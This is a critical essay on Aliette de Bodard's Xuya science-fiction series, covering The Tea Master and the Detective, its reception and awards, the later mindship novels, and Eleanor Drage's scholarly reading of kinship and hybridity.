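She then turned to science fiction, which has many galactic empires based on Rome but few based on Confucian societies, and those few tend to be ossified and exotically cruel. As a child she read so many books with strange versions of China and Vietnam that she decided the books must be set in a "Fake China". In Xuya she wanted Confucian cultures to be dominant as a matter of course, with scholars highly regarded and ships that are part of the family rather than the property of soldiers or traders.

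El-Mohtar praised much the same thing in the novella, which she thought "widens the meaning of space opera" by putting Asian customs where readers expect Western military conventions. Doyle's work suits this treatment because the British Empire is so prominent in his first chapter, where typhoid is the curse of "our Indian possessions" and London is the cesspool that collects the Empire's idlers. De Bodard keeps his wounded veteran and rude genius but leaves out Britain.

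De Bodard still keeps empire in the story, though. According to the cover copy, exiled scholars and powerful families rule the Scattered Pearls Belt. People judge a stranger's rank by an accent or an outdated pattern on a tunic. The Shadow's Child carried troops in a civil war, apparently for the imperial side, and the novella mourns the soldiers who died in the ambush regardless of what their attackers wanted. An Afghan reader could object to Watson's memoirs for the same reason. Asia's rise in this history also harmed other peoples. In de Bodard's guide to the series, Chinese fleets bring smallpox to the Americas about a century early, devastating the native peoples, most of whom the explorers consider barbarians.

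The novella is also in tension with part of the Milan speech. De Bodard responded to readers who found Xuya stifling by saying that she did not, and that science fiction had inherited from the American frontier the idea that family is a restraint and independence the only way forward. But in *The Tea Master and the Detective*, the best thing Long Chau has ever done is help a girl escape a powerful household. De Bodard had allowed in 2014 that family is "both a stricture and a comfort", and this plot depends on the stricture. "Postcolonial" describes her quarrel with older science fiction well, but the novella is not a story of colonised people against their colonisers.

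### Vietnamese or Chinese

In a note in her guide, de Bodard asks readers not to call the recent stories Chinese, and lists four early stories as exceptions. She draws on the culture of the Kinh, or Việt, the largest ethnic group in Vietnam, from whom she descends. She writes that Vietnamese and Chinese culture have similarities, but that this "doesn't mean they're interchangeable".

Several reviewers of the novella blurred Chinese and Vietnamese culture together. El-Mohtar wrote of "Chinese and Vietnamese cultures and customs", and garik16 (2018), in *SciFi/Fantasy Novella Review*, used a similar pairing. The Big Peat, reviewing the book for SFF Chronicles, placed it in a "Sino-Vietnamese Empire". Criminal Element's reviewer wrote only of "a decidedly Asian setting". The Frumious Consortium did mention the difference between the early and the recent stories, and admitted knowing too little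 Vietnamese history to recognize much beyond a couple of names.

Calling the empire in the 2018 novella Chinese is a mistake, though an understandable one. The introduction to de Bodard's own guide speaks of galactic empires "of Vietnamese and Chinese inspiration", which is true of the series as a whole. The mistake matters especially in a discussion of colonialism, because it credits the empire to one of Vietnam's former occupiers. China ruled northern Vietnam for roughly a thousand years, and in Xuya's history Đại Việt has to throw out a Chinese occupation as well as a French one.

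### Reviews and prizes

The reviews were mostly warm. Publishers Weekly thought the novella worked equally well as science fiction and as a murder mystery. Gary K. Wolfe's review in the March 2018 Locus, as extracted on de Bodard's page, called it "ingenious" and said it would satisfy newcomers while making them curious about the rest of Xuya. Grilo gave it eight out of ten. She liked the way a living spaceship, the most futuristic thing in the book, belongs to a culture with old traditions, and she wanted more.

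In her Locus review of the novella, Bourke stressed its focus on kindness and on choosing to do the right thing. In a second review, for Reactor, she compared it with Kelly Robson's novella *Gods, Monsters, and the Lucky Peach*. She thought both endings felt right and inevitable, but found only de Bodard's satisfying.

The Big Peat liked the book very much but found the mystery "a little rushed and easy" towards the end. He considers plotting de Bodard's weak point and would have liked to see more of Long Chau's deductions. This is a fair criticism of the puzzle, since much of the truth comes out through a rescue rather than reasoning the reader could have followed. Bourke was judging how the story of the two characters ends, which is much stronger. A reader on Worlds Without End shared The Big Peat's view more cheerfully, calling the mystery "just a bonus".

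Manhattan Book Review (2018) advised readers to have some familiarity with Xuya first, but garik16 had none and didn't miss it. RogerBW objected to the characters' habit of measuring time in "centidays", arguing that an empire of many worlds would surely stop caring how long a day was. A centiday is a hundredth of a day, or 14.4 minutes. Timekeepers in imperial China used the same unit, so de Bodard may have taken it from them.

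Readers grumbled most about the book's length and price. The 96-page hardback cost $40, which a commenter at Reactor thought was a lot until another explained that the publisher, Subterranean Press, makes fancy editions for collectors. Dear Author's reviewer gave the book an A but warned readers that it was short for a $4.99 ebook.

*The Tea Master and the Detective* won the 2018 Nebula Award and the 2019 British Fantasy Award, both for best novella. It was a finalist for the Hugo, Locus and World Fantasy awards in 2019, and the Xuya series was also a Hugo finalist. *Hugo Spotlight* (2019) lists the other novella finalists as Robson, Martha Wells, Seanan McGuire, Nnedi Okorafor and P. Djèlí Clark. The Hugo went to Wells's *Artificial Condition*, in which a runaway security robot makes friends with the mind of a ship. RogerBW also ranked it first on his ballot, with de Bodard's novella second.

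## Ships as wives, thieves and matriarchs, and what scholars made of them, 2019–2026

Long Chau and The Shadow's Child end their novella as colleagues. In later Xuya books, de Bodard let humans and ships become lovers and spouses, and then wrote about a ship whose family has good reason to fear her. She told Jonathan Thornton (2023), in *Interview with Aliette de Bodard (A FIRE BORN OF EXILE)*, that she keeps returning to Xuya partly because family is paramount there. Ships and humans have different ideas about bodies and time, and they have to learn to live side by side. She also called Xuya "a very unequal world" and didn't expect to do well in it.

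### A thief and a forged ancestor

In *Seven of Infinities* (2020), a scholar and a ship again investigate a death. The scholar, Vân, comes from a poor family and tutors a rich young woman called Uyên for the imperial examinations. When a stranger calls at Uyên's apartment and dies there soon afterwards, Vân investigates with a mindship, The Wild Orchid in Sunless Woods.

Sunless Woods and Vân both have something to hide. Sunless Woods passes for a respectable member of society, but she is a retired thief and finds respectability dull. Vân's secret is her mem-implant. Scholars rely on these implants to simulate their ancestors, but Vân has no educated ancestors. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Seven of Infinities*, she cobbled an implant together from the memories of other people's ancestors, which breaks a major taboo. It isn't illegal, but she expects to lose her job if her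 employers find out. Since the forgery works well enough for her to earn her living as a scholar, much of what the great families pass down in their implants may simply be a good education.

Vân finds a mahjong tile and a piece of a dead mindship, The Elephant in Grass, in a hidden safe in the apartment. She goes to the wreck and finds a second corpse. In "The Waiting Stars", a wrecked ship's family wanted her body back for a funeral, but here someone has taken a piece of a dead ship and locked it away with the valuables.

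The woman who died in the apartment was Hương Dinh. She, her sister Lâm and Vân were once friends in a group that worked against the government. The state caught the sisters and gave them exile implants, which eventually kill anyone who returns to a forbidden place. Lâm, who has lost her sister and found no treasure, poisons Vân and tries to take her mem-implant, because the secret of forging one would be worth a great deal on the black market. Sunless Woods reveals her own past while bargaining for Vân's life, but Vân's pupil Uyên gets her released. Uyên shames Lâm for failing in her duty to her dead sister, appealing to blood ties to save a woman whose own ancestors are borrowed.

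Vân and the ship, Sunless Woods, become lovers during the case. Neither has much power over the other, since Vân depends on her employers for a living, not on the ship. Each falls in love with someone who is partly an invention, and at the end they have to forgive each other for this.

### A proposal in a cell

*The Red Scholar's Wake* (2022) starts from a far less equal position. Pirates have attacked the ship of Xích Si, a scavenger who builds her own bots, and locked her in the hold of one of their vessels. The vessel herself, The Rice Fish, Resting, comes to see her. Rice Fish's wife Huân, the Red Scholar, led the Red Banner fleet until she died in an ambush. Rice Fish suspects a particular member of the pirate alliance of betraying Huân, but she has no proof and wants Xích Si's bots to find it. In return she offers marriage, which she describes as a business arrangement that will give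 Xích Si status and protection.

BingeBooks' *The Red Scholar's Wake* reprints the novel's first chapter, in which Rice Fish calls her prisoner, Xích Si, "child" and herself "elder aunt". Vietnamese speakers use kinship terms as everyday pronouns, so she isn't claiming to be a relative. But The Cinnabar Mansions used the same word to her own great-great-nieces, while Rice Fish uses it to a stranger she is holding in a room inside her own body. Xích Si answers with a pronoun for high officials.

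The proposal's terms are clear, but Xích Si can't safely refuse. If she does, she will become a bondsperson doing menial work on the pirates' ships. She can't go home, because the courts will assume that she has joined the pirates and sentence her to death. Nobody would believe that anyone had held a poor scavenger for ransom. If she contacts her six-year-old daughter, Khanh, the courts could treat the child as an accomplice.

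Rice Fish promises not to harm Xích Si and says that the Red Banner punishes rape with death. She also warns that other pirates may be less considerate, since a person doesn't need to be whole to handle bots. She insists that she isn't making this threat herself, but a prisoner might not hear the difference. Xích Si says yes, and reflects that she never had much choice.

Jenny Hamilton's *How to Level the Playing Field* (2023) follows what Rice Fish does about this. Rice Fish gives her new wife, Xích Si, a staff of three, weapons, and the power to lock the ship's consciousness out of her room. Without that power Xích Si, who lives inside her spouse, would never be alone. When the two are plainly attracted to each other, Rice Fish also gives her an override key. It opens every door on the ship and lets Xích Si leave the banner whenever she likes, though she would lose its protection. It also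 opens the heartroom, where a mother in the early stories sat and told tales to her young ship, and where Xích Si could do Rice Fish real harm.

The Frumious Consortium's *The Red Scholar’s Wake by Aliette de Bodard* (2023) argues that this isn't enough. The reviewer nearly gave up on the book at the proposal. Rice Fish does think about consent, in a passage the reviewer found tacked on, but, the reviewer writes, "She does not change the situation."

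That criticism is right about the wedding but too harsh on the marriage that follows. The lock and the key come too late to make the first "yes" free, but they let Xích Si refuse what comes next. The key will get her off the ship, though it can't stop a magistrate from executing her.

She comes closest to a free choice late in the novel, when an imperial censor offers her an amnesty if she betrays the pirates' citadel. She could then go home alive, but she refuses. Even this doesn't settle the matter, because a decent person might refuse without being in love with anyone.

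Rice Fish also has power over many people she isn't married to. Pirate society has a market, the Redeeming House, where people buy and sell indentures, and Xích Si realises that she could have ended up there. But children under the Red Banner can't be indentured, whereas in her old life she was always afraid that someone would sell Khanh. Xích Si eventually concludes that the pirates' world is no more monstrous than the one she came from, and Hamilton accepts this. It is a good reason for Xích Si to stay, but it doesn't excuse Rice Fish's treatment of the captives she didn't propose to.

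The ship, Rice Fish, has her own fears. Huân never wanted a romantic or sexual relationship with her, and Rice Fish doesn't believe she deserves one. On her page for *The Red Scholar's Wake*, de Bodard warns of one explicit sex scene between a human and a spaceship. A reader commenting on Hamilton's essay liked that Xích Si touches the ship's physical components and Rice Fish feels it, and contrasted this with McCaffrey's heroine, who is shut away and has little control over her own body.

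Salon Futura's review of *The Red Scholar's Wake* complains that de Bodard leaves unsaid a lot that could be said about a spaceship with a gender and a sexuality. She seems to have treated this as she treated sentience years earlier. She assumes that the ship, Rice Fish, is a woman who loves women, and gets on with the story.

Rice Fish is a mother as well as a wife. She helped to raise Huân's son Hố and made mistakes, and he now leads a rival banner and is estranged from both women. This reverses the earlier books, in which humans raised ships. At the end, the pirates elect Rice Fish as the new Red Scholar, and most of the fleet gives up raiding to guard merchant ships. Hố refuses and leaves with his banner.

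*A Fire Born of Exile* (2023) returns to the Scattered Pearls Belt. De Bodard told Thornton that she based it on *The Count of Monte Cristo* and the Chinese drama *Nirvana in Fire*. A betrayed scholar, Quỳnh, comes back in disguise to ruin the people who left her for dead. The ships are less central. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2023), a technologist called Hoà takes over the repair of a damaged mindship from her ailing sister and falls in love with Quỳnh, who has agreed to teach her about mindships. The reviewer found the book's toddler mindships cute.

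### The ship who takes children

The ship in *In the Shadow of the Ship* (2024) is the most frightening in the series. The Nightjar, Thirsting for Water fled a war decades ago and carried her family to safety, but she has been badly damaged for years. The family still lives aboard, and she demands a Tribute from them. Children go into her dead zones and never come out. *Liz Bourke Reviews In the Shadow of the Ship* puts the number at thirty so far. De Bodard's page for the book describes Nightjar as "ship, matriarch, savior, killer".

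The heroine, Khuyên, grew up there. Broken Engines' *In the Shadow of the Ship* (2024) mentions that when she was a child, her cousin Anh invited her into the dead zones and she refused. At sixteen she ran away and became a magistrate. Four years later she returns for her grandmother's funeral and finds that children are vanishing more often. Anh begs for her help, then disappears too. Khuyên sets out to find her with Thảo, a woman who seems to know more than she should about Khuyên and the ship.

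Nightjar takes her family's children, although she is a relative in every sense that the series recognises and has saved the family's lives. Before her, a reader might have thought that Xuya made powerful artificial minds safe by making them relatives, who wouldn't want to hurt the people around them.

One reply is that she is ill. She can act but can no longer speak to the people aboard in words, so nobody can ask her to explain herself or talk her out of it. She might never have done this in good health. But Minds live for centuries and go to war, and several of de Bodard's ships have been seriously harmed. If kinship restrains a Mind only while she is well, her family will need some other protection when she is not. The Honoured Ancestress lost many of her memories when Quyen repaired her on Prosper Station, but nobody there had to give up a child.

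The ship's illness also doesn't explain why the elders, who know about the Tribute, have kept quiet. If a strange ship had taken thirty children, their parents would surely have gone to a magistrate. Khuyên is herself a magistrate, with the right and duty to act, but Bourke points out that she has never told any other authority because it would destroy her family and the community she was born into. Kinship makes Nightjar more dangerous here, since the people with the most reason to report her can't bear to.

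They are also in her debt. Nobody aboard Nightjar can say how many children their rescue was worth, so the family never finishes paying.

Consent is even more doubtful here than in Rice Fish's hold. Xích Si was an adult who heard the terms. The people who fled the war may have agreed to something, but the children they hand over did not, and the ship who takes them is also their home. Khuyên's life shows that a child can refuse and a teenager can leave, but leaving meant giving up everyone she knew, and the critical voice in her head still sounds like Nightjar's. In a passage that Bourke quotes, a kiss feels wrong to her because "no one had ever taught her to value her own happiness". Someone brought up like that may find it hard to say no even when she is free to.

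Family loyalty has one good effect in this story. It brings Khuyên back, and she goes into danger for Anh, as Lan Nhen did for her great-aunt. A magistrate with no relatives aboard might never have heard of the Tribute.

De Bodard complained to Locus in 2021 that mothers in fiction are usually dead, estranged or controlling, and said she tried to write fuller relationships. Khuyên's mother neither loves nor accepts her, and Nightjar is a controlling matriarch on a monstrous scale, so this time de Bodard uses the types she had objected to. In the same interview, she recalled feeling she ought to blow up the station in *On a Red Station, Drifting*, because that is how Hollywood films end, and having to fight the impulse. Blowing up Nightjar would kill the family Khuyên wants to protect.

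This is the latest Xuya book listed in SF Encyclopedia's *de Bodard, Aliette*, which its editors updated in October 2025.

### Drage's reading

In *The Planetary Humanism of European Women's Science Fiction* (2024), Eleanor Drage, a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, discusses Xuya alongside novels and stories from Britain, Italy and Spain. She draws on *On a Red Station, Drifting*, *The Citadel of Weeping Pearls* and "Immersion". She doesn't base her argument on *The Tea Master and the Detective*, and she finished her book before Nightjar appeared.

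Drage objects to the Enlightenment view of humans as self-contained individuals. She wants a humanism without fixed ranks of race and gender, which she calls "planetary humanism", a term from the scholar Paul Gilroy. She borrows the "nomadic subject" from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, meaning a self that has no fixed core and changes through its encounters with others. An "assemblage" is a being made of unlike parts. She uses "queer" in Judith Butler's sense, to cover whatever resists a settled identity, not only sexuality.

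A Mind fits all of these descriptions, and no single category covers it. Drage's best evidence is the scene in which Linh, the runaway magistrate, first meets the Mind of Prosper Station. Linh has read all about Minds, but what she sees might be a throne or a tree with too many thorns, and its metal twists like a fish on land.

Drage then looks at how the characters talk about the Mind's health. Lady Oanh examines the Mind like a physician, checking the balance of her humours and her *khi*, or vital force. When the *khi* stagnates, the Mind begins to lose her integrity. Drage thinks a being made of so many different parts is bound to be fragile, but she doesn't regard this as a defect. Being open to harm from others also means being open to connection with them, and she thinks a community can grow from that.

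Drage finds the same openness in the deep spaces of *The Citadel of Weeping Pearls*. An officer steps through a gateway, and his limbs seem to move at different speeds. The Empress's youngest daughter reaches in and pulls out her lost sister, who is now translucent and wears clothes that keep changing. Drage sees them as people no longer defined by race, gender or species, whose ties to one another bring them back.

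Drage's account explains well why Minds are so hard to classify, but it is more optimistic about fragility than the ships' experiences justify. The Honoured Ancestress loses memories because of her fragility, and The Shadow's Child has flashbacks of boundaries giving way in deep spaces. Nightjar is as much a hybrid as any other Mind and more fragile than most, and the community that has grown up around her is terrified.

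Drage also misreads the Honoured Ancestress in places. She describes her as an elderly descendant of the ruling family whose life technology has extended, and treats the station's Mind as a separate being whose health depends on her. The Ancestress is the Mind. Drage quotes a passage that points this way, in which Lady Oanh gives the Mind a family name, a father, a mother who bore her and a life of five generations so far. Drage's reading separates the old woman the family loves from the machine they live in, but the oddity of Prosper is that they are the same person. Her argument about hybrids would be stronger without this mistake.

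Drage's other main claim is that kinship is something people do as well as something they inherit. She takes this from Butler, who argues that family roles exist because people keep performing them, and can change if people perform them differently. Her example is a conversation between Linh and Lady Oanh, who thinks Linh has betrayed her family by leaving them behind in a war. Linh replies that blood ties "are what we make of them", and that a true friend can hear your heart in the song of your zither. Drage notes that Linh is also appealing to a shared memory of Vietnamese landscapes, which may no longer exist by then. Exiles can make kin out of a common culture even after losing the place it came from.

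Both speakers are human, and Linh badly needs shelter, so the scene is weak evidence about ships. The later books have better examples. Rice Fish and Xích Si sign a contract and become a family through what they do afterwards, such as handing over a key or coming to the rescue. Vân has made herself an ancestor out of spare parts, but her society would disgrace her for it, and an appeal to Lâm's real sister saves her.

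Drage recognizes that a family can also use its rituals to keep people from leaving. In Nicoletta Vallorani's *Sulla Sabbia di Sur*, another of the novels she studies, a tribe of amphibious women insists that a girl called Asia go through their initiation and stay in the swamp. Asia refuses and leaves with a band of friends, and Drage admires her for choosing her own community. Khuyên also got away and had a career and a life elsewhere, but she went back after her grandmother died.
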